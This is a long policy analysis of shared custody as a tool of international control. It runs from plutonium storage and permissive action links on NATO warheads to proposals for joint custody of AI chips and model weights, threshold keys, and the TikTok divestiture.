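Governments had already considered a permanent custodian for plutonium, another bomb material. Reprocessing plants extract it from used reactor fuel, and some countries planned to use it in new fuel. Under its founding statute of 1956, the IAEA can require countries that receive its help to deposit surplus plutonium with it, but must return the plutonium promptly when they need it for permitted uses. From 1978 to 1982, a group of government experts tried to turn this clause into a general system of international plutonium storage.

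Countries could not agree on how much plutonium was surplus, or on what a country would have to show to get its plutonium back from the store. Those that planned to burn plutonium in reactors wanted it released on request, once they had stated a peaceful use. Others wanted firmer evidence that it would go into a reactor. If release were easy, the store would do little more than give the world notice of a withdrawal. But strict conditions could leave a power station idle because foreign governments doubted the electricity company's plans.

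Governments never adopted the scheme, and in 1997 nine countries agreed instead to publish yearly figures for their civilian plutonium. The IAEA's 2005 expert report identified a similar weakness in multinational reprocessing plants, listing the return of separated plutonium to customers as a drawback. Storage protects against misuse only until the owner withdraws the plutonium, and owners must be able to withdraw it for peaceful use.

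### American warheads on allied bases

In the late 1950s the United States began supplying its NATO allies with aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act barred it from transferring the weapons themselves, so American detachments kept custody of the warheads while the host countries' forces operated the delivery systems. Either government could prevent a launch of the Thor missiles in Britain, because a dual-key arrangement required a British officer's key to start the launch and an American officer's key to arm the warhead.

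In May 1962, officials told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the United States had deployed about 500 warheads for allied forces by early 1961, when it paused deployments, and would have about 1,580 in place by July 1962. According to the minutes, *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), they also conceded that selling the delivery systems had created a strong commitment to supply warheads for them.

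Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured 15 weapons installations from Britain to Turkey in late 1960 and disliked what they saw. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, summed up their finding in the committee's *Executive Session* (1962), a closed hearing with General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to become NATO's commander. Holifield said the United States had technical custody of the weapons, but for practical purposes had turned them over to friendly nations and kept only "token custody".

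The worst case was the aircraft on quick alert, which stood by the runway with bombs loaded and a foreign pilot ready to take off. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos scientist on the tour, recalled years later that he had asked a young American sentry what he would do if the German pilots ran to their planes without authorisation. The sentry was unsure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs, according to Gizmodo Australia's retelling.

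The law did not settle whether this was acceptable. Holifield pointed out that the act mentioned only transfer and possession, not custody, and he thought possession had in effect passed to the allies in some places. The committee was not neutral, since it had opposed looser custody for years. But a military task force reached a similar view in 1961, according to *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum for President Kennedy. The task force judged that weapons for American forces were adequately protected against seizure, and it recommended stronger procedures for those meant for allied units. Holifield said that by September 1962 a new inspection had found great improvement.

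The danger depended partly on politics in the host country. The committee feared espionage, sabotage and what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which officers might seize the weapons during a coup. He had just read that gunmen had narrowly missed French President Charles de Gaulle, and did not know who might govern France after him. An American detachment strong enough to deal with a few rogue pilots could not have held off the host country's army.

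The Soviet Union also cared who actually controlled the warheads. National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy told the committee in May 1962 that the Soviets knew about the deployments and accepted American custody as a fact. Other officials at the briefing did not want details about custody on the alert aircraft publicized until new locks had made it more effective. Senator Henry Jackson called the deployments proliferation and feared they would spoil the chance of getting the Soviets to promise not to arm their own allies. Moscow could not inspect the bases, so its acceptance depended on trusting American control, which the committee had found to be weak on its own tour.

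### A lock instead of a guard

Agnew's better idea was an electronic lock on the weapon, with Americans holding the master control. Officials called it a permissive link, and later a permissive action link. A weapon fitted with one will not work until someone enters the right number. The 1961 memorandum to Kennedy described a system in which custodians would receive the number only when someone with authority ordered them to fire.

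In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims for the lock, ranked by difficulty. His analysis accompanies *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), the White House order in which Kennedy approved the programme.

| Aim | Wiesner's view of the locks then available |
|---|---|
| Stop a single deranged person | Existing safeguards already did part of this; locks would probably be decisive |
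| Meet the legal and political requirements of American control | Outside the scope of his review |
| Stop unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or battle | Locks would certainly deter it |
| Make weapons useless to an organised group or foreign power that seizes them | Not fully possible until weapons could destroy themselves when someone tampered with them |

A guard has to notice that something is wrong and then use force, perhaps against people he works with every day. A lock requires no such judgement, and sending more soldiers does not make it easier to open. But it does not keep the weapon on the base. A government that seized a locked warhead could have its engineers try to bypass the lock or extract the plutonium. Guards were therefore still needed to delay and report a theft, and the lock gave the United States more time to respond.

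The technology was simple enough for a crash programme. Aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock. On some bombs, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, without which the bomb could not go off. Custodians would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for several short-range weapons, in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no device for the Davy Crockett, a weapon small enough for front-line troops to carry.

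The cheapest option for installing the locks, at $2.9 million, covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the broadest, which cost $23.4 million and included the weapons of American forces in Europe. Wiesner expected installation to take until August 1964. In March 1963 the government gave the project the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). Officials had decided not to wait for the locks before sending more warheads to Europe, so the number of weapons under the old form of custody grew for a time.

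### Who holds the number

The protection a lock gives depends on who knows the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, including the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held the code, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it was without the lock, but an attacker could again get everything he needed at one base by forcing or persuading the officer to reveal it. Keeping the code at a distant headquarters made a seized weapon less useful to an attacker, but also made it less certain that authorized forces could use the weapon.

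Communications in Europe were poor. Holifield's committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. The US State Department's partly declassified *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, from 1961, records that Wiesner mentioned a four-hour communication delay. Lemnitzer warned that American forces might be left with useless weapons if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that had the numbers. The 1961 task force thought the enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorise their use.

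Wiesner answered that a president could send commanders the numbers that unlock the warheads as a crisis grew worse. This would restore readiness, but it would also remove the protection just when frightened commanders were most likely to act without orders. A release rule for warheads therefore has to specify who may send the numbers and what happens if that person is dead or unreachable. Designers of shared locks for AI chips face the same choice.

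Holifield and Lemnitzer both supported locks on weapons near foreign forces but doubted the need for them where Americans had sole control. Holifield particularly objected to locks on American ships, where he thought they would only cause delay. Kennedy's order nevertheless covered both American and allied forces in NATO. His advisers had also considered misuse by Americans, which a system designed only against foreigners would not have addressed.

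The locks also made the allies more dependent on Washington. An ally could refuse to fly its aircraft, but it could not use an American bomb unless the United States sent the code to unlock it. Bundy defended the deployments partly as an alternative to separate national arsenals, which he feared would follow if the alliance's common nuclear position broke down. West Germany and Italy never built bombs, though they had other reasons for restraint. France, whose leaders doubted that an American president would risk American cities for Europe, had tested its own bomb in 1960.

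## Shared custody of AI chips and model weights

Governments could place AI chips or model weights under shared custody, as they have done with uranium and warheads. They could also fit chips with locks like those on American warheads in Europe. Chips are easier to hold in custody than weights, because a developer that hands over weights may have kept a copy.

### Gathering chips in declared sites

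The most detailed plan for chips is in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would give each country 120 days to move its large clusters of chips into sites it has declared to a joint technical body. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

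Each country would list its chips and their locations, and update the list every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until the body certified its destruction.

Ownership of the chips would not change. Large data centres would stay where they are, with inspectors inside. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

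The main benefit of shared custody is that violations become easier to recognise. The 1946 plan would have made any national uranium mine a violation. Similarly, any large cluster outside a declared site would be a violation, whatever it was running. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips inside declared sites were doing. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a site would have to shut down if inspectors could not determine this.

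The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster below the draft's size limit would be too slow to be of much use. The size limit would have to fall as training methods improved, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

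A lower limit is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find smaller sites, they would rely on each country's police and sales records, which works only if that country's government wants to find them.

Gathering chips does little to prevent breakout, because the host country still has them. Scher and colleagues accept that a country could leave the agreement with its data centres intact. If everyone had dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their draft agreement keeps the chips so that people can keep using existing AI. They also argue that chips in a few known places would be easier for other countries to monitor and disable, and that a government expecting this would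 be less tempted to break out. As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks or military strikes on a site that is developing superintelligence.

### Chips in a third country or within a rival's reach

The location of a data centre matters if deterrence depends on the threat to disable it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it become overwhelming. They favoured remote sites, where an attack would kill fewer people. Scher and colleagues do not require remote sites because they think data centres can probably be shut down without much collateral damage.

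An attack would be a severe punishment, but the owner might not believe that a rival would risk war over a training run. The attack could also come too late, after someone had copied the weights to another site.

Rivals could instead put most of their chips in a third country. Suppose the United States and China each sent 100,000 chips to a neutral host and kept 20,000 at home. A training run that takes 100 days on all 120,000 would take at least 600 days on the 20,000, so if one government broke the agreement, the others would have much more time to respond. In the compliance condition, this reduces G, the gain from cheating, provided each side has only 20,000 chips at home, so someone would still have to count those chips.

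The host would then have 200,000 chips within its borders, more than either of the rivals. It might lack the engineers to use them, but it could sell access or give in to pressure from one side. The 1946 planners wanted to spread plants among several countries for a similar reason. Splitting the chips among two or three hosts would make each host less powerful but give inspectors more places to watch.

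No two rivals have tried shared custody of AI chips and model weights. The closest real case is a campus that American companies will help run in a friendly country.

### The American and Emirati campus

In May 2025 President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would help operate it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and that their customers will be checked.

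The Emirates have the land and the electricity, but they depend on the United States for chips. Until July 2026, advanced chips for the Emirates needed a licence, so Washington could decide on each export. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the general licence requirement but exempts the Emirati government, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American ones.

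*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) names the two Emirati companies as G42 and Core42. The American list includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep the exemption.

The United States has therefore partly replaced controls on shipments with controls on ownership. American authorities would have more power over the managers of an American G42, but the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati government can now buy its own chips without a licence.

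The main worry in Washington is that G42 might serve Chinese customers. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) describes critics who fear that Beijing could rent the computing power, which would give China the use of the chips without anyone smuggling them. According to Freifeld, Senator Elizabeth Warren also objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of the Trump family's crypto company.

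A second American rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It probably applies to G42 as well, because the July rule left restrictions on particular uses in force even for exempt companies. To enforce it, officials need to know who the customers really are, and a Chinese company could hide its identity by renting through an intermediary.

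There is little experience to judge the arrangement by. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the first phase was complete, with two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. That is 4% of the planned campus. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* describes a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE as the next larger part of the plan.

If the Emirates seized the campus, American staff could do little to stop them, just as the small American detachments on NATO bases could have done little against a host's army. But the Emirates would lose future chips and probably American military support, which matters to them because Iran is across the Gulf. The arrangement does nothing to reassure China, which has no part in running the campus and no right to inspect it.

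### Chips that need a licence to run

The American government can stop chip sales to the Emirates, but it cannot switch off the chips already there. Engineers have proposed chips that would make this possible. Each chip would have an allowance of computation. Once it had used that up, it would stop or slow down drastically unless it received a new licence with a valid digital signature.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes two main designs. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some essential function. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The other design puts a separate processor in a protected enclosure beside the AI chip, where it checks everything that goes in and out. The enclosure is easier to protect, but the whole design depends on that one processor.

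The length of the licence determines how much computing a host could do with seized chips. Suppose the host seizes 10,000 chips just after a renewal, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples.

| Length of licence | Operations the host could still complete |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

Licences would have to last less than three days to keep the host below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, and a larger cluster would need even shorter ones. A failure at the licensing office over a long weekend could then stop every hospital and bank that depended on the chips.

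A licence also makes it safer to leave a chip in another country as a hostage, because the host country cannot run the chip without the licence. It could still destroy or study the chip.

None of this is ready. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, including these:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection; export controls; cloud companies refusing service |
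| Near-term | Chip registers; software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Off-switches inside chips; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. For the most important mechanisms, Ansari puts the total at six to eight years or more. Governments can demand such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, which Ansari expects to stop being the case between about 2032 and 2036. Work that began in 2026 might therefore finish just in time or slightly too late. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

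Ansari also doubts that any chip can withstand a determined state that has it in a laboratory. Tampering should instead leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as it does with IAEA seals. Attacking chips one at a time would be slow and expensive for a country with thousands of them, so Ansari considers a hidden flaw introduced during manufacture the more serious danger. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the chips in use and the factories that make them.

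The political objection may be harder to overcome. Whoever issues the licences can switch off another country's AI, a power the IAEA has never had over reactors. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such enforcement. If the United States alone held the signing key, China would have good reason to keep using its own unlocked chips.

### What software escrow does

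Companies have long used escrow to protect customers that depend on a supplier's software. The supplier deposits the source code, the human-readable version of the program, with an escrow agent. The contract lists the events that allow the agent to release the code to the customer, typically the supplier's bankruptcy, the end of support or a serious failure to maintain the software.

Usually the customer tells the agent that one of these events has happened, and the supplier then has a short time to object. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the code until an arbitrator or court decides. A careful customer also pays the agent to check that the deposit is complete and that the program can be built from it.

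Holding model weights in escrow could protect a country that relied on a foreign model. If the provider cut off access in breach of their agreement, the escrow agent would release the weights to the country, which could run them on its own chips. This would be a stronger guarantee than a promise of access, but the provider would have to trust the agent with its most valuable asset, and intelligence agencies would want to steal it.

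Software escrow is not designed to restrain the supplier, which keeps and uses its own copy. An agreement to hold back a dangerous model would require the developer to stop using the weights itself until agreed conditions were met. Those conditions would also be harder to judge than a supplier's bankruptcy, a common condition for release in software escrow. The parties might agree to release a model once it was safe and then disagree about the tests, much as governments once failed to agree on when to release stored plutonium.

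### Splitting a key among several holders

A single agent can be bribed, hacked or pressured by its own government. To avoid relying on one, the parties could encrypt the weights and split the key among n holders so that any k of them, but no fewer, can use it together. This is called a threshold key, and the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting one in 1979.

Take a key that any two of three holders can use. The secret is 7, and the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The person setting up the key picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at the secret:

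f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The holders receive the values of f at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 (reduced from 13) and 5 (reduced from 16).

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out where it starts. If their positions are x₁ and x₂ and their shares are y₁ and y₂, the secret is

(x₂y₁ − x₁y₂) / (x₂ − x₁) (mod 11)

| Holders | Calculation | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (2 × 10 − 1 × 2) / 1 = 18 | 7 |
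| 2 and 3 | (3 × 2 − 2 × 5) / 1 = −4 | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | (3 × 10 − 1 × 5) / 2 = 25/2, which becomes 3/2 | 7 |

In the last row, dividing 3 by 2 means finding the number that gives 3 when doubled. That number is 7, because 14 leaves a remainder of 3.

A single holder learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A secret of 7 with a slope of 3 fits that point, but so does 4 with a slope of 6, or 0 with a slope of 10. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits with exactly one slope, and since the slope was chosen at random, all 11 are equally likely. Real keys use numbers nearly 80 digits long, so guessing is hopeless.

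In this simple version, the person who sets up the key knows it, and so does anyone who later puts two shares together. More elaborate methods let the holders create a key jointly and each do part of the decryption, so nobody ever sees the whole key. But these methods protect only the key, and anyone who can read the decrypted weights can copy them.

### Which decisions could need joint consent

The parties could require several signatures at four points in a model's life.

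| Decision | How consent would work | If someone acts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Chips run only with a joint licence | The run needs other, unlocked chips |
| Deploying the model | Keyholders jointly decrypt the weights for approved chips | The operator needs an unencrypted copy |
| Copying it to another site | Keyholders approve the new site | Partners may never know where all the copies are |
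| Releasing the weights publicly | All parties agree to publish | Nobody can reverse it |

The first decision can be shared without new chips. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval before any permitted run above 10²² operations began, and either could refuse or ask for changes. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of the building. This is in effect a two-of-two key, except that the operator could physically start the run without the signatures, and the inspectors could then only report it.

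Releasing weights deserves the strictest rule because it is permanent. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had openly released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using those models, so their draft only limits training them further. Pausing a training run could require far fewer signatures, since the parties can resume it later.

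### The copying problem

Iran gave up possession of the enriched uranium it shipped to Russia in 2015, but a developer that deposits its model weights may still have a copy. The agent can check that the deposited file is identical to the model in service, but this check does not show whether other copies exist.

Custody of weights therefore needs one of two additions. The first is proof that no other copy exists. Weights can run to terabytes, and Ansari notes that this may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice. A site could also limit how fast data leaves. At 10 megabits a second, a two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to send. Such a limit is useful against an outside thief but much less useful against the site's owner, who can carry out a hard drive.

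The only convincing proof that no outside copy of a model exists would probably be joint custody from the start of training. If the parties trained the model inside a jointly guarded site and searched everyone and everything leaving it, there might never be an outside copy. They would need to check the site continuously for as long as the model mattered. An engineer could still leave knowing how to train a similar model. Such proof is no longer possible for existing models, because nobody can reconstruct everything that has happened to their files.

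The other addition is control of the chips needed to use a copy. This limits large-scale use better than small-scale use. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a one-terabyte model could run on a cluster small enough to escape MIRI's rules. A cluster that size would not let a country automate its research with thousands of copies of the model, but it might be enough for someone who wanted expert help with a weapon.

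The parties could also combine the two methods by encrypting the weights so that only chips at the joint site could use them. A stolen file would then be useless without the key. This requires chips that keep the decrypted weights hidden even from the people running the data centre. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the existing form of this protection did not yet work across many chips at once, as frontier models require. Baker and colleagues want governments to build small clusters for verification that both sides can physically secure. Such a cluster might also be used to test a model before the parties were ready to share custody of a full data centre.

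### Deadlock and emergency access

Requiring more signatures makes misuse harder, but it also makes it more likely that a missing holder will block legitimate use. Suppose each holder is unreachable 5% of the time, a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining any one share, and these events are independent. The results are then as follows.

| Rule | Legitimate users can act | Thief can act |
|---|---|---|
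| One holder | 95% | 5% |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 85.7% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of three holders to agree is better on both counts than relying on a single holder, but holders with political interests are not independent. If the three are the United States, an American ally and China, the first two can act together without China's consent. China would probably insist that all three holders agree, or on a two-of-two arrangement as in MIRI's draft. Either would let both China and the United States block any action.

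Deadlock can also weaken an agreement without anyone breaking it. In MIRI's draft, a change to the training limits lapses unless both governments support it. If they disagree for two years while training methods become three times as efficient each year, a legal training run will produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computation when the limit was set. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits alone, but only for 30 days.

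When chips need licences to run, the parties have to decide what happens if one of them does not respond. If the chips stop, an outage or a dispute could shut down public services. If they keep running, a partner that wants them to continue can stop responding. Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems of joint control.

A limited emergency licence might be a reasonable compromise. A neutral party could, for example, release enough licences for 500 of the 10,000 chips to run for a week. Those chips could keep essential services going but could complete only about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, well below MIRI's limit for a new model. The parties would also need to cap renewals, because otherwise the neutral party could renew the licence every week and emergency operation could continue indefinitely.

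### If the host seizes the site

A host that seizes ordinary chips can use them until they wear out, while licensed chips stop working when their allowance runs out. The weights are harder to protect, because a site running a model has already decrypted them. Designers could make the hardware erase its keys when someone tampers with it, as some safes for warhead components could destroy their contents. But a false alarm would then shut down the data centre, and a host that had prepared might already have a copy of the weights.

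Unlike uranium, model weights can be copied, so each partner can keep an encrypted copy in its own country. If the host seizes the shared chips and weights, the other two partners can use a two-of-three key to decrypt their copies and run the model elsewhere. The host would then have the model but not a monopoly on it, provided that the others had kept enough chips outside its territory.

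## TikTok: a change of ownership after code inspection was judged inadequate

Nobody has yet put a frontier AI model under shared custody, but the US government has forced a change of ownership on software it decided it could not verify. TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users in 2024, belonged to ByteDance, a company founded in China. Its recommendation algorithm learns from each user's behaviour and selects the videos they see. American officials feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance hand over data about Americans or quietly promote some videos and suppress others. They negotiated with the company for two years over a system of inspections, rejected its final offer in March 2023, and told it to sell TikTok. Congress made that demand law in 2024.

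### Project Texas

TikTok submitted its last proposal on 23 August 2022. The company publicly called the effort Project Texas. Both sides later described the terms in sworn statements, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) reprints.

Oracle, an American cloud computing company, would store Americans' personal data in the United States and block unauthorised transfers. Some data could still go to ByteDance, including public posts and scrambled user identifiers for routing traffic. ByteDance could also receive personal data in emergencies and legal cases, under rules that the US government would approve.

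ByteDance would keep writing the software, but Oracle would inspect it, and a second inspector would check Oracle's work. A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would run the American service. The government would approve its three directors, who could have no ties to ByteDance and would owe a legal duty to the United States. Only Oracle and this subsidiary could deploy new code, and they would run and train the recommendation algorithm in Oracle's cloud. For certain violations, the government could also order TikTok to shut down temporarily in the United States within three days.

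The proposal therefore combined monitoring with custody. Americans would hold the data and operate the software, while ByteDance would still own the subsidiary and the code. The government never signed the agreement, but TikTok voluntarily adopted some of the measures.

### Two billion lines of code

David Newman, a senior national security official at the Justice Department, explained the rejection to the court. ByteDance had told the government in 2022 that TikTok's code had 2 billion lines. Microsoft Windows has about 50 million. Oracle estimated that reviewing the code would take it three years even if nobody changed it, and ByteDance's engineers changed it regularly.

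TikTok's expert, Christopher Simkins, had once represented the Justice Department on the committee that screens foreign investments. He called the comparison with Windows misleading, because the 2 billion lines included everything on TikTok's servers, while the iPhone app had only 18.6 million. The draft agreement committed Oracle to finishing its first review within 180 days. Oracle would scan the code automatically, compare any open-source parts with the public versions, and have people read selected portions. After that, reviewers could concentrate on changes to the code and run the finished program in a sealed environment to see what it did.

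Reviewing 2 billion lines of code in 180 days would mean covering about 11 million lines a day. Oracle's three-year estimate would still require about 1.8 million a day, so automated tools would have to do most of the reviewing on either schedule. These tools are good at finding familiar kinds of security flaw but are less likely to find a harmful function that a skilled engineer has disguised as an ordinary one.

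Newman's better argument was that even a perfect review of the code would not be enough. TikTok's staff could manually boost a video, which is called "heating", and users could not see that they had done it. Heating has ordinary commercial uses, but staff could also use it to spread propaganda. Newman imagined that a foreign adversary invaded an American ally, and that videos attacking America's relationship with that ally then became common on TikTok. The videos might be popular, TikTok's staff might consider them newsworthy, or Beijing might have asked for them. A user would see the same thing in all three cases. Newman called TikTok's legitimate and illegitimate activities "externally indistinguishable", and Vaynman and Volpe found the same problem with dual-use weapons technology.

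Simkins replied that each heating campaign had an identification number. The subsidiary would have to approve each campaign, and Oracle and an independent monitor would compare the records with TikTok's written policies. These checks would probably expose an employee who boosted a video in secret. They would be much less useful against one who boosted a permitted video on Beijing's behalf, since the records would not show the motive.

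The two men disagreed about data in a similar way. Newman said monitors might see data leaving for China but could not tell an engineer's legitimate request from one made for an intelligence agency. Simkins answered that the draft allowed few such transfers and gave the government a say over the exceptions. They even disagreed about what the draft permitted. Newman said ByteDance had refused to stop sending American data to China to train the algorithm, whereas Simkins said the training would happen in Oracle's cloud.

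Newman contrasted TikTok with foreign investments that the government had been able to approve. If a Chinese company bought a business near a military base, for example, the government could bar Chinese citizens from the building, put a guard at the entrance and check the video footage. The presence of any Chinese citizen inside would then be a violation, just as any national uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. Newman saw no equally clear rule for an algorithm that ByteDance would continue to develop.

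### A penalty that missed its target

The shutdown power looked like a strong deterrent because ByteDance would lose one of its most valuable markets, making L, the loss that follows detection in the compliance condition, very large. But the government would have to detect a violation first. Newman also objected that the power covered only listed violations, so officials could not use it merely because intelligence agencies considered TikTok dangerous. Simkins pointed out that the list included using unreviewed code and failing to protect data, and that the government alone would decide whether a violation had occurred.

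Both points overlook the difference between ByteDance and the Chinese state. Newman said that Chinese law could require ByteDance to help the authorities and keep their requests secret, and that Chinese agents would not fear American fines or prosecutions. The Chinese government would get the intelligence or propaganda while ByteDance bore most of the loss from a shutdown, so a penalty on the company would deter the government only to the extent that it cared about ByteDance's business.

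Newman also gave reasons for distrusting ByteDance itself. In 2022 the company dismissed four internal auditors who, according to *Forbes*, had improperly tracked journalists through their IP addresses. Simkins replied that ByteDance had not yet signed the agreement or put all its controls in place. The incident is good evidence that staff would misuse data when they could, but it did not test the controls TikTok was offering.

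The US government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had ever made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, though it said ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside the United States in response to Chinese demands. If officials were right that manipulation would be nearly impossible to detect, the lack of evidence was only weak reassurance.

### The divestiture law in court

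The law of April 2024 made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to provide TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025, unless ByteDance carried out a "qualified divestiture". As the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) explains, the President had to find that the sale met two conditions:

1. A foreign adversary would no longer control the app. Control includes a combined stake of 20% or more held by people or companies based in an adversary country such as China, and also covers anyone under their direction.
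2. The American business would have no operational relationship with former affiliates under an adversary's control. The law specifically rules out cooperation on operating the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data.

The second condition matters because a former owner can keep influence without holding shares, for instance by supplying software that the new owner cannot replace.

TikTok argued in court that its proposed agreement would protect national security with less harm to free speech. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in December 2024, even though it assumed that the government had to meet the most demanding constitutional test. The judges treated the dispute over Oracle's review as a matter of judgement rather than fact, and deferred to the government. They also thought a sale would avoid most of the free speech problems that Project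 Texas itself would have raised by giving officials a continuing role in running a major communications platform, including a power to switch it off.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without a dissent, but on narrower grounds. It relied on the danger to Americans' data and did not endorse the argument about manipulated videos. It also applied a less demanding test, so the government did not have to show that a sale was better than every alternative. The opinion mentions that data sharing between ByteDance and its American subsidiary is difficult to monitor. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing separately, thought the software's size and complexity might make violations impossible to detect. He called his observations tentative because the court had only two weeks to decide.

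The rulings are therefore weak evidence that inspection would have failed. The courts decided that the government was entitled to believe it would, and nobody had tried the full system.

### The joint venture

ByteDance kept control for a year after the legal deadline because President Trump repeatedly put off enforcing the law. A September 2025 order gave the company until 23 January 2026, according to Chain Store Age. The algorithm was a major obstacle. The Chinese government had vowed to block its sale, and TikTok's lawyers had called rebuilding it within the law's restrictions "not remotely feasible", as CBS News reported. The parties settled on a licence that let ByteDance keep the algorithm and the American business use it.

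SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reports that the deal closed on 22 January. The shareholding figures come from Fortune's (2025) description of a staff memo by TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
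| ByteDance | 19.9% |

The new investors include Michael Dell's family office, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). The US government, which has taken shares in some other companies, is not among the owners.

ByteDance's 19.9% stake is just under the legal limit of 20%. The law adds together the stakes of all owners based in adversary countries, so another 0.1% held by Chinese owners would have reached the limit. It therefore matters which investors hold the 30.1%. Axios reports that some of them are American.

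The division of work is closer to the rejected proposal than the new shareholdings might suggest.

| | Proposal of 2022 | Joint venture of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the American service | ByteDance | ByteDance 19.9%, others 80.1% |
| Board | Three directors approved by the US government | Seven directors, most of them American |
| Americans' personal data | Oracle's cloud | Oracle's cloud |
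| Code review | Oracle, with a second inspector | The venture, with Oracle |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance develops it; the subsidiary trains and runs it in Oracle's cloud | ByteDance licenses it; the venture retrains and updates it in Oracle's cloud |
| Rules on content | TikTok writes them; the subsidiary oversees their use | The venture decides |

ByteDance will also continue to earn meaningful revenue from the American business (Fortune, 2026). Under the deal, it kept certain commercial activities, including advertising and online shopping.

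The new owners also inherited managers. According to Parameter, Chew sits on the board, and the venture's chief executive is Adam Presser, who gave evidence for TikTok in the court case. Keeping experienced managers is a sensible way to run a complicated service, but the directors who represent the new investors may depend on them to explain the software, much as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed owner depends on an informed subordinate.

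### Arguments over the licence

Fortune argues that the venture largely follows Project Texas, which the government had rejected as inadequate. The algorithm licence is the most doubtful part, because the law prohibits any cooperation with ByteDance on operating the algorithm. Supporters can reply that using a licensed copy differs from operating the algorithm jointly. The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data, tests it and decides on updates, and ByteDance no longer has the authority to order changes.

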